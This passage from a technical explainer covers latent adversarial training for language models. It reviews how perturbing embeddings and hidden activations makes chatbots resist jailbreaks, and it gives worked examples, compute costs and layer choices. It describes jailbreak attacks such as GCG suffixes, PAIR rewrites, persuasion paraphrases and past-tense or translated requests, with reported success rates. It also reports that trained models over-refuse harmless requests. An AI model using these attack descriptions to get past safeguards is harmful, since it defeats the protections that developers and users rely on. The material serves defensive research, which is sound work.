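With δ = η × sign(∇L), each slope is multiplied by its own sign, so the last term equals η times the sum of the slopes' absolute values. If the slopes are 0.3 and −0.2 and η is 0.1, the term is 0.1 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.05. Training on the perturbed activations therefore penalises steep slopes at that layer, which tends to make the loss closer to a straight line and the single step more reliable.

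The resulting model scored 85.9% on clean images and 47.1% under the same PGD attack, after 105 minutes of training. Seven-step PGD training was more robust, scoring 84.9% on clean images and 51.6% under attack, but took 383 minutes. On CIFAR100, the one-step method's accuracy fell to zero under attack, while the version with hidden perturbations scored 26.3%.

The choice of layers mattered. Park and Lee's main results used the first two of the network's four blocks of layers. When they perturbed the pixels and only the two deeper blocks, accuracy under attack fell to 0%. When they perturbed all four blocks, it was 47.3%, but accuracy on clean images dropped to 81.4%. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, however, who cared about clean accuracy, had got better results as they extended the perturbations to deeper layers. The best layers to perturb may depend on the goal, and we can't infer from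 either experiment which layers to perturb in a chatbot.

### Word vectors and better language understanding

In language, researchers moved the attack to word embeddings. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow did this for text classification in 2017. In 2019, *FreeLB*, by Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, did the same for BERT and RoBERTa, transformers that researchers fine-tuned for tasks such as judging whether one sentence implies another. *FreeLB* stated that its goal was accuracy, not security. Adversarial training usually made image classifiers less accurate on clean images, but it seemed to make language models more accurate.

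FreeLB runs several PGD steps on the embeddings of each batch. Each backward pass gives gradients for the perturbation and, with almost no extra computation, for the weights. Standard PGD training uses the weight gradients only for the final perturbation. FreeLB averages the weight gradients from every step and then updates the weights once, so the model trains on several perturbed copies of each example with about as much computation as standard PGD training needs for one. On GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, FreeLB raised BERT's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of RoBERTa, a stronger model, from 88.5 to 88.8.

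Zhu and colleagues also argued that an adversary that perturbs embeddings is strictly stronger than one that edits text, because it can make changes that no text edit can. This is true only for text edits that fit inside the ball of allowed perturbations, which Zhu and colleagues kept small so that the perturbed sentence would keep its meaning.

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, changed what the adversary tries to do. Instead of pushing the model away from the correct answer, it looks for a small perturbation of the embeddings that changes the model's output as much as possible, and the trainer adds a penalty for that change:

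total loss = ordinary loss + λ × max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D(output on x + δ, output on x)

Here D measures the difference between two sets of output probabilities, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty uses only the model's own outputs, so it can be computed without correct answers. SMART has a second component, which stops any single update from changing the model's outputs too much.

With both components, BERT's accuracy on RTE, a GLUE task with only about 2,500 training examples, rose from 63.5% to 71.2%. Most of this gain did not require the adversary, since accuracy reached 70.8% with the limit on updates alone. It reached 71.2% with the adversarial penalty alone. On MNLI, a similar task with far more data, the adversarial penalty helped more than the limit on updates. Accuracy was 85.4% with the penalty alone, 84.8% with the limit alone, and 84.5% with ordinary fine-tuning.

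Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, used the same kind of penalty in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. Their method, ALUM, trained BERT normally for 500,000 steps, then with the penalty for another 500,000. Adversarial steps take longer, so they also trained BERT without the penalty for 1.6 million steps, which took about the same time. On SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, ALUM scored 90.8, compared with 89.6 for the longer ordinary training and 88.5 for the standard model.

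ALUM also did better on a version of SQuAD that adds distracting sentences to the passages, scoring 60.4 against 56.2 for the longer ordinary training. Adding sentences is very different from slightly changing a word vector, so this is early evidence that training on small continuous perturbations can help with a different kind of failure. However, the added sentences were still ordinary text, and the failures were wrong answers rather than harmful behavior that developers had trained the model to avoid.

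Kitada and Iyatomi moved the perturbations from the word vectors to the attention mechanism, which determines how much each word draws on the others.

### From accuracy to jailbreaks

The goal changed in 2024, when Casper and colleagues perturbed hidden layers, including those of a ResNet-50 image classifier, to protect models against triggers and attacks that were absent from training. At about the same time, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues asked whether perturbing a chatbot's embeddings could protect it against jailbreaks written in text (*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, 2024).

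Their method, CAT, starts from a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. A 10-step search finds a perturbation of the request's embeddings that makes the harmful answer more likely. Training then changes the weights to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under that perturbation. It also includes ordinary conversations so that the model doesn't start refusing everything. A variant called CAPO omits these conversations and instead compares the model's answer probabilities with those of the original model.

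CAT's main attraction was that it took less computation than R2D2, an earlier method. R2D2 trained on adversarial suffixes, which are strings of tokens that an attack called GCG adds to a request. It needed 2,565 forward passes to find one suffix, while CAT needed 10 forward and 10 backward passes to find a perturbation. Xhonneux and colleagues estimated that CAT reduced computation over a whole training run by a factor of at least 299.

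The protection carried over to text. After CAPO training, Phi-3-Mini, a small model, resisted every attack in the main tests, although the tests covered only 40 harmful requests. Fine-tuning another model, Gemma, in the same way but without the perturbations brought no improvement, so the perturbations were essential. Xhonneux and colleagues also found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but explained how to build a bomb when the request began "Could you please". It had learned to refuse commands phrased like those in its training data. They noticed a similar sensitivity to phrasing in their own models.

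*MixAT* (2025) describes later tests that were less favourable to CAT. One used PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies. Xhonneux and colleagues had reported success rates of 10% against a CAT-trained version of the model Zephyr and 40% against R2D2. In the *MixAT* tests, the rates were 42.5% against CAT and 7.5% against R2D2. Both teams used 40 requests from the same collection, so which defence looks better can evidently depend on the details of the attack.

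A paraphrase of a harmful request can have embeddings far from those of the original, so a ball around the original doesn't cover it. MixAT tries to fix this by rewriting the request with one of 40 persuasion strategies in about half of its training batches, then searching a ball around the rewritten version. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. An attacker succeeds on a request if at least one of several attacks works. The last column is the share of harmless requests the model answered, out of 250 chosen because they can look harmful.

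| Training | Attacker succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No added defence | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Perturbed embeddings (CAT) | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Paraphrases | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| Both, in separate batches | 37.5% | 32.8% |
| Perturbed paraphrases (MixAT) | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 15.0% | 47.6% |

Combining the two attacks worked much better than using either alone, and perturbing the paraphrases worked better than training on the two attacks separately. Generating all the attacks in advance on the original model, instead of updating them as the model trained, raised the attacker's success rate from 25% to 52.5%. MixAT was still vulnerable, mostly to GCG. Adding GCG suffixes to the training helped, but increased the training time from under two hours to almost thirteen.

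The MixAT model refused most of the harmless requests, which is a serious drawback for ordinary users. By including paraphrases in training, *MixAT* also partly abandons the hope that continuous perturbations could replace unfamiliar text. The model's protection against PAIR shows some transfer, because PAIR's prompts were not in the training data, but those prompts are rewritten requests, like the training paraphrases.

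Newer work extends this approach. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, report that adversarially trained models still fail when someone puts a harmful request in the past tense or translates it into another language. They attribute this to training sets that cover too little of the range of possible prompts. Their method uses a diffusion language model to generate varied but plausible prompts for a given answer, then applies continuous perturbations to those prompts. They report substantially better robustness than earlier methods. WARDEN, the method in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keeps the embedding attack unchanged and gives more weight to the examples where the attack does the most damage.

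## Running one round of training, step by step

The steps below make up one round of LAT for a chatbot that should refuse harmful requests, using Sheshadri and colleagues' losses. Their training data pair each harmful request x with a refusal c and a harmful answer r. A separate dataset contains ordinary requests with helpful answers.

1. The trainer takes a batch of harmful requests and runs the model up to the layer under attack, which gives the activations f(x).
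2. The adversary creates a perturbation δ for each request, starting from zero or a random vector inside the ball.
3. The rest of the model, g, processes f(x) + δ. The adversary computes its own loss, which is low when r is likely and c is unlikely.
4. A backward pass gives the slope of that loss for every entry of δ, while the weights stay frozen. The adversary moves δ a step downhill and, if δ is now longer than ε, scales it back to length ε.
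5. The adversary repeats steps 3 and 4, usually 8 or 16 times in all.
6. The trainer holds δ fixed, runs the model with δ added, and computes the defence loss, −log P(c) − log(1 − P(r)).
7. The trainer runs the model on ordinary requests without any perturbation and computes a second loss, the benign loss.
8. The trainer adds the two losses and takes one gradient step on the weights. Some implementations repeat steps 6 to 8 with the same δ.
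9. The trainer discards δ and moves on to the next batch.

Step 6 treats δ as a constant, although new weights would change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this when δ is the single worst perturbation in the ball, because the gradient for the weights is then the same whether or not the calculation accounts for how δ would change. In LAT the gradient is only approximately right, because PGD may miss the worst perturbation and a targeted adversary doesn't maximise exactly the loss that the trainer minimises.

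### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the attacked layer has only two activations, and their values on some harmful request are h = (1, 0.5). Suppose the rest of the model reduces to one score, s = w·h + b, with w = (−1.5, 2) and b = −2. The model gives the harmful answer with probability P = 1/(1 + e^−s) and otherwise refuses. Here s = −1.5 + 1 − 2 = −2.5, so P is 0.076.

Let ε be 1. The score rises fastest in the direction of w, which has length 2.5, so the worst perturbation is w divided by its length:

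δ = (−1.5, 2) / 2.5 = (−0.6, 0.8)

This moves the activations to (0.4, 1.3) and raises the score by 2.5, to 0, so the harmful answer now has a probability of 0.5. PGD finds this δ easily because the slope is the same everywhere. Starting from zero, it would reach the edge of the ball in five steps of length 0.2.

With only two possible outputs, both parts of the defence loss equal −log(1 − P), so we need only one of them. Its slope with respect to the score is P, which is 0.5. Multiplying the perturbed activations by 0.5 gives the slopes for the weights, (0.2, 0.65), and the slope for b is 0.5. A gradient step of size 1 subtracts these slopes, giving w = (−1.7, 1.35) and b = −2.5.

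Without a perturbation, the probability of the harmful answer falls to 0.029. With the old δ, it is 0.194. But the worst direction has changed with w, and the new worst perturbation, about (−0.78, 0.62), gives 0.205.

An ordinary training step on the unperturbed activations, with the same step size, would have lowered the clean probability only to 0.065 and the worst-case probability only from 0.5 to 0.46. The model already refused this request 92% of the time without the perturbation, so the gradient of the ordinary loss was small. The perturbation creates a case the model gets wrong half the time, so the gradient and the update are larger.

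### Protecting ordinary ability

The same update can also make the model less likely to answer harmless requests. Suppose a harmless request has activations (−1, 1.5), and the same score determines whether the model answers it. The update lowers the probability of an answer from 0.924 to 0.773. This request has a large second activation, so most of the drop comes from the fall in the second entry of w from 2 to 1.35. The fall in b adds to the drop and makes refusal more likely on every request.

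One remedy is to fine-tune on benign answers with the benign loss −log P(y), where y is a good answer from the dataset. In the example, adding this term for the harmless request brings the probability that the model answers it back up to 0.825 after the same step. The worst-case probability of the harmful answer is then 0.237 instead of 0.205, so the model is somewhat less robust.

The alternative is a KL penalty, which keeps the model's predictions on ordinary requests close to those of the original model. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. With P* for the original model's probabilities and P for the current model's, the penalty at each position is:

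KL = sum over tokens t of P*(t) × log(P*(t) / P(t))

At the first update, the two models are identical, so the penalty and its gradient are zero and don't affect the update. After the step in the example, the penalty is about 0.08, and from then on it pushes the probability of answering the harmless request back towards 0.924.

The two losses have different targets. In the earlier example, "So long and thanks for", the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. If the dataset's text continues with "the", fine-tuning on that text pushes the probability of "the" towards 1. The KL penalty discourages changes to either probability, whichever word the dataset contains.

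Sheshadri and colleagues used benign fine-tuning for Llama-2 and the KL penalty for Llama-3, both with requests from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They suspected that fine-tuning would do harm when the dataset's answers are worse than the model's own, which is more likely for a more capable model such as Llama-3. They report that the KL penalty generally worked better in practice, but their main results use only one method for each model, so we can't tell from them how much the penalty helped. The penalty preserves the original model's faults on ordinary requests, and it needs an extra pass through the original model to get P*.

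Later implementations vary. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, which uses LAT to stop models from repeating private details from documents, combines benign fine-tuning with a KL penalty at half the weight. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* uses neither the fine-tuning nor the penalty.

### Attack steps, weight updates and adapters

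The table compares three LAT set-ups from 2026. The jailbreak set-up is the version of LAT that *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* compared with its own defence. The privacy set-up is from *Trusted Model Environment*, and the classifier set-up is the standard LAT baseline in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*.

| Purpose | Attack steps | Weight updates per attack | Weights trained | Learning rate for weights |
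| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 16 | 4 | Rank-64 adapter | 0.00008 |
| Hiding private details | 8 | 2 | Rank-64 adapter | 0.00005 |
| Classifying text | 8 | 1 | All | 0.00001 to 0.00002 |

*Latent Personality Traits* also takes 16 attack steps and 4 weight updates per batch, and trains a rank-64 adapter. Making several updates per batch goes back to 2024, when Sheshadri and colleagues took four training steps on each of 100 batches to make a model forget the Harry Potter books. Training is much shorter in the privacy set-up (60 rounds) than in the jailbreak one (500 steps).

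Reusing δ for several updates saves computation because finding it takes most of the work, but δ becomes outdated as the model changes. In the two-dimensional example, a second update against the original δ lowers the harmful probability under it to 0.122, but a new search would find a perturbation that gives 0.138. The training loss therefore makes the model look slightly safer than it is. The gap could be larger with thousands of dimensions. In the MixAT experiments, preparing every attack in advance more than doubled the attacker's success rate.

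An adapter is a small set of new weights that researchers train while the original ones stay frozen. The usual kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, a rank-64 adapter has two matrices of 4,096 by 64, or about 524,000 weights in total. In the privacy set-up, the adapter is about 2.1% of the model's weights. An adapter also makes the KL penalty easy to compute, because switching it off restores the original model.

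It is unclear whether adapters make LAT less effective. Sheshadri and colleagues used rank-64 adapters with one method of removing dangerous knowledge and trained the full feedforward weights with another. In a Harry Potter experiment, they combined an adapter with a differently shaped bound on δ, and the model forgot less but kept more of its general ability. Since they changed both at once, the adapter may not have caused these differences.

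The adversary has its own step size. In the jailbreak and privacy set-ups, this is a learning rate of 0.001, so how far δ moves also depends on how steep the loss is and how the optimiser scales its steps. The classifier set-up divides the gradient by its length and makes every step ε/5 long. Eight such steps total 1.6ε, which is enough to get from the centre of the ball to its edge with some room to change direction on the way.

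### Counting the cost

The simplest way to measure the compute used in training is to count forward and backward passes. Sheshadri and colleagues' jailbreak training, which attacked both the embeddings and deeper layers, used nine times as many passes as the same refusal training without an adversary. This measure is rough because some passes take much more compute than others.

A finer measure is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. For a model with N weights and a text of T tokens, a forward pass takes about 2NT operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight per token. Computing slopes for the activations takes up to 2NT more, and computing slopes for the weights takes another 2NT, so an ordinary training step takes about 6NT. One PGD step takes at most 4NT, because it doesn't compute slopes for the weights and its backward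 pass can stop at the attacked layer.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training* applies this to Llama-3.1-8B with an attack at layer 4 and eight PGD steps:

- Attack: 8 forward passes and 8 partial backward passes, 29.5NT
- Weight update: forward and backward passes with and without δ, 12NT
- One extra forward pass to set up the attack, 2NT

The total is 43.5NT operations, or about 167 trillion for a 512-token example. That is roughly seven times the compute of an ordinary training step, and the attack accounts for two thirds of the total.

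LoRA adapters do little to reduce this total. The trainer can skip computing slopes for the frozen weights, but the backward pass must still go through the whole network to reach the adapters in the lower layers. The adapters mainly save memory, because the computer no longer has to store slopes and optimiser data for every weight.

### Low-rank defence and a smaller model for the attack

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training* (July 2026) presents a method meant to make both the update and the attack more efficient. He, Lin and their colleagues tested it on language models they had fine-tuned as classifiers, for example to judge whether a film review is positive.

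To make the update cheaper, they freeze the whole model and insert a small trainable correction at one layer:

corrected h = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The matrix R picks out 64 directions in the activation vector, and Rh gives the vector's current values along them. The correction replaces those values with Wh + b and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Training adjusts only R, W and b, which on average make up 0.0118% of the model's weights. The backward pass can stop at the corrected layer.

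The researchers prove that attention can carry a perturbation from an uncorrected earlier token into the last token at the next layer, so a correction this small has to cover more than the last token. When they corrected only the last token, GCG suffixes still succeeded against the smallest model, Pythia-1.4B, 61% of the time. Correcting the last 20 tokens reduced this to 26%.

To reduce the compute needed for the attack, the trainer runs PGD on a surrogate, a copy of the model with 25% of its feedforward neurons removed. The trainer scores each neuron by multiplying its activation by the slope of the loss with respect to that activation, taking the absolute value, and summing the results over a small set of training texts. This score estimates how much the loss would change if the neuron's activation were zero. After finding δ on the surrogate, the trainer adds it to the full model's activations.

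The method depends on perturbations found on the surrogate also working on the full model. Without pruning, GCG succeeded against the trained Pythia classifier 26% of the time. With a quarter of the neurons removed, it succeeded 33% of the time, and training took about 20% less compute. With half of them removed, it succeeded 89% of the time, almost as often as with no defence. When a quarter were removed at random, it succeeded 95% of the time. On a spam-detection task, however, removing a quarter by score cut GCG's success rate from 26% to 8%.

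Across three models, the complete method used an average of 29.6% fewer operations per training step than standard LAT. The saving was about 16% for Llama-3.1-8B, 41% for Qwen-2.5-3B and 31% for Pythia-1.4B. The Llama figure matches what the researchers' compute formula gives for a surrogate as large as the full model, so pruning appears to have saved nothing there. Part of the Qwen saving comes from attacking layer 18 instead of layer 8, which shortens the backward pass regardless of either technique.

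On real hardware, the time per step fell by 31.8% for Pythia but only 12.7% for Qwen. He, Lin and their colleagues attribute Qwen's smaller saving to fixed costs, such as starting each operation on the graphics processor. Memory use fell much more, from 25 to 11 gigabytes for Pythia and from 56 to 15 for Qwen. The memory saving may matter more than the time saving to a researcher with one modest graphics card.

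The lower-compute method was less robust than standard LAT on film reviews. GCG succeeded against Llama 15% of the time, compared with 2% after standard LAT, and against Pythia 33%, compared with 14%. Random suffixes succeeded against the Qwen classifier 38% of the time, compared with 6%. On the spam task, the lower-compute method was more robust, with attacks succeeding 8% of the time, compared with 29% after standard LAT. These tests cover only classifiers, so they don't show whether the method would protect a chatbot from jailbreaks. It should still save computation on chatbots, because the attack and update work the same way for both kinds of model.

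### Signs of trouble

Sheshadri and colleagues found that LAT was hard to configure and that its results depended heavily on the dataset, the choice of layers and the size of the perturbation. A researcher can catch many problems early by recording the loss under attack, the loss on the same requests without an attack, and the loss on ordinary requests during training.

If the loss under attack stays high however long training continues, the task may be impossible. In the two-dimensional example, the activations for the harmful and harmless requests are about 2.24 apart. If ε is larger than that, the ball around the harmful request's activation contains the harmless one, and no choice of w and b can make the model refuse everywhere in the ball and still answer the harmless request. Sheshadri and colleagues had a similar problem when removing dangerous knowledge. When ε was too large at one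 of the layers they attacked, the adversary prevented the model from forgetting anything.

The obvious response is to reduce ε. Casper and colleagues also kept each perturbed activation between the lowest and highest values in the current batch, to prevent the adversary from producing activations far from the model's normal ones.

When the attack barely raises the loss, the model may have become robust, but the attack may also be broken, and the training loss looks good in both cases. Running the same attack on the original model helps distinguish the two, since it should succeed there. If it doesn't, the next thing to check is the length of δ. When the steps are too small for δ to reach the edge of the ball, increasing ε has no effect, and the adversary needs larger steps or more of them. With a surrogate, the researcher should also check that δ raises the full model's loss.

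If the attack works on the original model but not on the trained one, a longer search from several random starting points is a better test of the trained model. It may find a failure that 8 or 16 steps missed, but it can still miss a hidden switch like the one described earlier.

The term −log(1 − P(r)) becomes infinite if P(r) rounds up to 1. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, even 0.999 rounds to 1, so a very successful attack can produce an infinite loss. Later arithmetic turns the infinite loss into "not a number" (NaN). Updating the weights with that result spreads the NaN values and ruins the model. Dividing the attack's gradient by its length causes a similar error when the gradient is exactly zero.

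Sheshadri and colleagues describe handling NaN values and interleaving ordinary fine-tuning as key to stable training. The simplest precautions against NaNs are to compute the loss in 32-bit numbers, add a tiny constant to any length used as a divisor, and skip any update that contains a NaN. These don't help if the training itself is unstable, as it was when they tried to combine LAT with R2D2's adversarial suffixes.

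**The model refuses benign requests, or stops making sense.** The loss under attack can't be used to detect this, because it is very low for a model that refuses everything. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, the same LAT settings damaged Llama-3.1-8B much more than Qwen-2.5-7B. Llama's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 84.5 to 17.4, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.2 to 58.7. Its answers to harmful requests also became much less fluent. Qwen's scores fell only from 80.2 to 76.5 on IFEval and from 74.3 to 72.7 on MMLU. Settings that work for one model may therefore need retuning for another, and most of the damage to Llama would not have shown up on a knowledge test alone.

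For the benign test, Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the same style as their harmful ones, which would reveal whether a model had only learned to refuse that style. OR-Bench, a larger collection made to detect unnecessary refusals, serves the same purpose.

If benign performance drops, the trainer can give the benign loss more weight, replace benign fine-tuning with a KL penalty, reduce ε, lower the learning rate or stop training earlier. Using −log(1 − P(r)) as the defence loss can also help, because its slope shrinks as the harmful answer becomes unlikely, so it has less effect on the weights. Minimising log P(r) has no such limit, and training could keep distorting the model to make an already improbable answer even less probable. *Trusted Model Environment* also excludes from the defence loss any token whose probability is already below about 0.7%.

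## Choosing the layers, token positions and size of the perturbation

An adversary that can change activations without limit can always make the model fail. If a developer wants a model never to output the word "kill", an adversary that can edit the final layer only has to add a large vector that raises the score of "kill", and training the layers below cannot prevent this. Jermyn gave this example in *Latent Adversarial Training* and proposed several limits. The adversary should not edit the last few layers. It should change only a small share of the activations in a layer, perhaps 10%, because otherwise it could replace the model's internal state entirely. Each change should also have a maximum size, since one extreme value can break the output in ways unrelated to safety.

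Jermyn thought that adding 5 to an activation would be acceptable. In a layer with 4,096 activations, increasing 10% of them by 5 each gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 101. Two LAT set-ups from 2026 use bounds of 6 and 2, so by this measure they restrict the adversary much more.

One respondent objected to capping the change to each activation separately, because the adversary might then be unable to flip a hidden switch like the one described earlier. They proposed limiting the total change instead, so that the adversary could make a few large changes or many small ones. The limit could apply to the L2 norm of the changes or to their L1 norm, which is the sum of their absolute values. Adding 5 to one activation gives a norm of 5 in either case. Adding 0.1 to each of 50 activations also gives an L1 norm of 5, but an L2 norm of only about 0.71.

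This affects which weaknesses the adversary finds. Suppose the loss is roughly linear near the starting point, with slope gᵢ for activation i. The most that an adversary with budget ε can add to the loss is:

L1 budget: ε × (largest |gᵢ|)

L2 budget: ε × √(sum of gᵢ²)

If the loss has a slope of 0.01 with respect to each of 4,096 activations, a budget of 6 adds only 0.06 to the loss under the L1 norm but 3.84 under the L2 norm. If one activation has a slope of 0.64 and the rest have none, both budgets add 3.84. An L1 adversary is therefore good at finding single activations that strongly affect the loss, while an L2 adversary can also exploit weaknesses spread over many activations. Sheshadri and colleagues used L2 bounds, as did both 2026 set-ups.

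The reply also suggested that changes in later layers should use up more of the budget. Jermyn agreed, and wanted to derive the cap from the model's weights. If weights and inputs are around 1 and each layer has N neurons, activations can grow by a factor of at most about N per layer. But with 4,096 neurons and 32 layers, that allows values of around 10^115, which is too large to be a useful limit. A tighter version multiplies the maximum factors by which each layer's weights can stretch a vector, but even a factor of 1.5 per layer comes to about 430,000 over 32 layers. Researchers have instead found workable bounds by trial and error.

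### Which layers to attack

Casper and colleagues compared layers by running LAT at one layer at a time in DeBERTa-v3-large, a 24-layer language model that they trained to recognise descriptions of people being injured. To make the attacks comparable, they set ε at each layer to the same proportion of the activations' norm. They measured how well the model separated injurious from harmless passages, both in ordinary text and in text that people had written to fool such classifiers. Averaged over three training runs, most early layers gave fairly good results, and layer 3 gave the best.

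For Llama-2-7B-chat, they chose layer 4 of 32. They also tried perturbing the queries, keys and values inside the attention heads, but perturbing the residual stream directly worked consistently better. A head compares the query at one position with the keys at others to set how much each position's value contributes. One likely reason for the difference is that a changed query affects only how one head weights the other positions, whereas a change to the stream reaches every later component.

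In the image classifier ResNet-50, they attacked a much later point, after the last block of convolutional layers, where only an averaging step and the final classification step remain. Attacks this close to the output, which Jermyn warned against, can be useful in a classifier if the bound on the perturbation is small enough. The adversary can then raise a wrong class's score only by a limited amount, so training teaches the network to give the right class a wider lead.

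These layer choices relied on knowing how the trained models performed under attack. The DeBERTa sweep repeated Casper and colleagues' experiment on robustness to human-written attacks, so it identified the layer that worked best against those attacks. A developer worried about an unknown attack can't choose a layer that way, and might get worse results than the best layer in a sweep suggests.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that attacking several layers at once usually worked better than attacking one. Their rule of thumb was to attack four evenly spaced layers, with a separate bound on the perturbation at each layer. They attacked the embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 for jailbreaks, and layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 for backdoors.

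Attacking several layers may help because training can respond to an attack at one layer by making the next few layers remove the disturbance, which would not address a harmful concept that forms in later layers. But four perturbations are also stronger than one because they all add to the same residual stream. If they point the same way, their combined length can reach 4ε, even without amplification by the layers in between. A comparison of one layer with four at the same ε therefore varies both the size and the location of the attack.

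Attacking a single layer can work better than attacking evenly spaced ones. Sheshadri and colleagues found this when they removed dangerous knowledge with RMU, a method that picks a layer and trains the model so that dangerous text produces a fixed random vector there. They got the best results from attacking the layer just before the RMU layer. The failure described above, where too large an ε stopped the model from forgetting, came from attacking an even earlier layer. The random vector had a length of 6.5, so a perturbation that grew to about that length by the time it reached the RMU layer could cancel it completely.

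### Where models are most fragile

In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) attacked every layer of 12 open models, one layer at a time, using 100 harmful requests. Their basic attack adds a random vector instead of searching for a harmful direction. They rescale the vector to have the same mean and standard deviation as the activation vector it is added to.

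With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this worked on 41% of the requests at the most vulnerable layer, and 96% of the requests had at least one layer at which it worked. The figures for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct were 45% and 89%. Using the gradient to choose the direction raised success at the most vulnerable layer to 82% for Llama and 74% for Qwen.

These perturbations are large compared with most LAT perturbations, although Gu and colleagues describe them as minor shifts. The squared length of a vector equals its number of entries times the sum of its squared mean and its variance, so a random vector with the same mean and variance as the activation has the same length. If the two are roughly at right angles, which is typical when the mean is close to zero, adding the random vector turns the activation by about 45 degrees.

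The most vulnerable layer varied between models. On a test set of successful attacks, it was layer 9 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, layer 14 in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the base version of Qwen-2.5-7B, which has no safety training, it was layer 27, at the top of the model's 28 layers.

Gu and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for 20 steps with random perturbations at their vulnerable layers, and blended the resulting weights with the original ones to preserve general ability. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the success rate at the most vulnerable layer fell from 36% to 13%, and the most vulnerable layer changed from 14 to 19. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate fell only from 35% to 30%, and the most vulnerable layer changed from 17 to 14. A developer who picks layers by testing the original model may therefore need to test again during training.

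It isn't clear that the most fragile layer is the best one to train on. An attack can succeed at a layer because it brings out a harmful behaviour that the model has learned, or because it damages the model's ability to refuse. It can also just break the model. *Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation*, an analysis of how LAT changes refusal, describes a case where steering at layers 2 and 3 made every response invalid. The good results from training at layer 3 of DeBERTa and layer 4 of Llama-2 are consistent with this, since a smaller perturbation at an early layer need not break the model. We therefore can't judge a layer without knowing the size of the perturbation.

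### The same bound at different depths

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so activation vectors usually get longer with depth. Suppose an activation vector has a length of 10 at layer 8 and 60 at layer 24. A perturbation of length 6 is then 60% as long as the activation at layer 8 and 10% as long at layer 24. If the perturbation is at right angles to the activation, it turns the vector by about 31 degrees at layer 8 and 6 degrees at layer 24.

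These angles matter because most transformers rescale the stream to a standard length before each component uses it. Doubling both the activation and the perturbation leaves the rescaled vector almost unchanged, so the perturbation's length relative to the activation describes the attack better than its absolute length. A fixed ε allows a smaller relative change in later layers, which is roughly the effect requested in the reply to Jermyn.

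At the embedding layer, a fixed bound ε on the perturbation can be much too large. If every token embedding in a model had a length of 1, no two could be more than 2 apart. A bound of 6 at each token would then let the perturbation turn any token into any other, so the allowed region around a bomb-making request would include every harmless text with the same number of tokens. A model that refused everywhere in that region would refuse all of those texts too, and would not be useful.

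The same layer number can also fall at different relative depths in different models. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* gives one LAT setting for four models, with attacks at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24. Layer 24 is about 57% of the way up Gemma-2-9B (42 layers), 75% up Llama-3.1-8B and 86% up Qwen-2.5-7B. In Gemma-2-2B, which has only 26 layers, it is 92% of the way up, so the layer 24 attack was close to the output.

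*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* avoids this by placing the attacks at fixed proportions of each model's depth. The attacked layers are 7, 16, 25 and 32 in Ministral-8B (36 layers), 8, 19, 29 and 38 in Gemma-2-9B, and 6, 14, 22 and 29 in OLMo-2-7B (32 layers). This makes the locations comparable across models, but ε is still the same at every layer of every model.

### Which token positions to perturb

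Sheshadri and colleagues perturb activations only at the prompt's tokens, because the adversary optimizes the perturbation on a harmful answer and the model is then trained on a refusal. Suppose the harmful answer starts "Sure, here are the steps" and the refusal starts "I can't help with that". If the adversary also perturbed the answer, it might find a vector that works well at the position of "steps". During training on the refusal, that vector would be added to an unrelated word, and if the refusal were longer than the harmful answer, its last tokens would have no perturbation.

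Perturbing only the prompt's positions avoids this problem. In a chatbot, tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the activations at those positions are the same whatever answer follows. The adversary can therefore compute δ using the harmful answer, and the trainer can add the same δ when training on the refusal.

An untargeted adversary doesn't need this restriction, because it attacks the same answer the trainer wants the model to give. Unlearning from plain documents doesn't need it either. In Sheshadri and colleagues' loss for removing knowledge by gradient ascent, the adversary adds δ to a passage's activations to make that passage likely, while the trainer tries to make it unlikely.

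Perturbing only the prompt also makes late layers less risky to attack. In Jermyn's example, the adversary adds "kill" directly to the vector from which the model predicts the next word. A prompt-only adversary can't do this for most of the answer, because the model predicts every word after the first from vectors at the answer's own positions. The adversary can influence those vectors only through attention in the layers above the attack. However, the model predicts the first word from the last position before the answer. If the attack covers that position at a late layer, the adversary can change the first word almost directly, for example from "I" to "Sure".

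The disadvantage is that the model never trains against perturbations made while it is answering. Gu and colleagues tested these by adding a perturbation at every step as the model generated its answer. The attack succeeded more often as the answer got longer, and the model's predictions moved steadily further from its normal ones. Each word generated under perturbation becomes part of the input for the next step, so the effects accumulate.

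### Published settings

The table lists where several experiments applied perturbations and how large the perturbations could be. The chatbots' results appear later, with the tests on jailbreaks and removed knowledge.

| Set-up | Model | Where the perturbation goes | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
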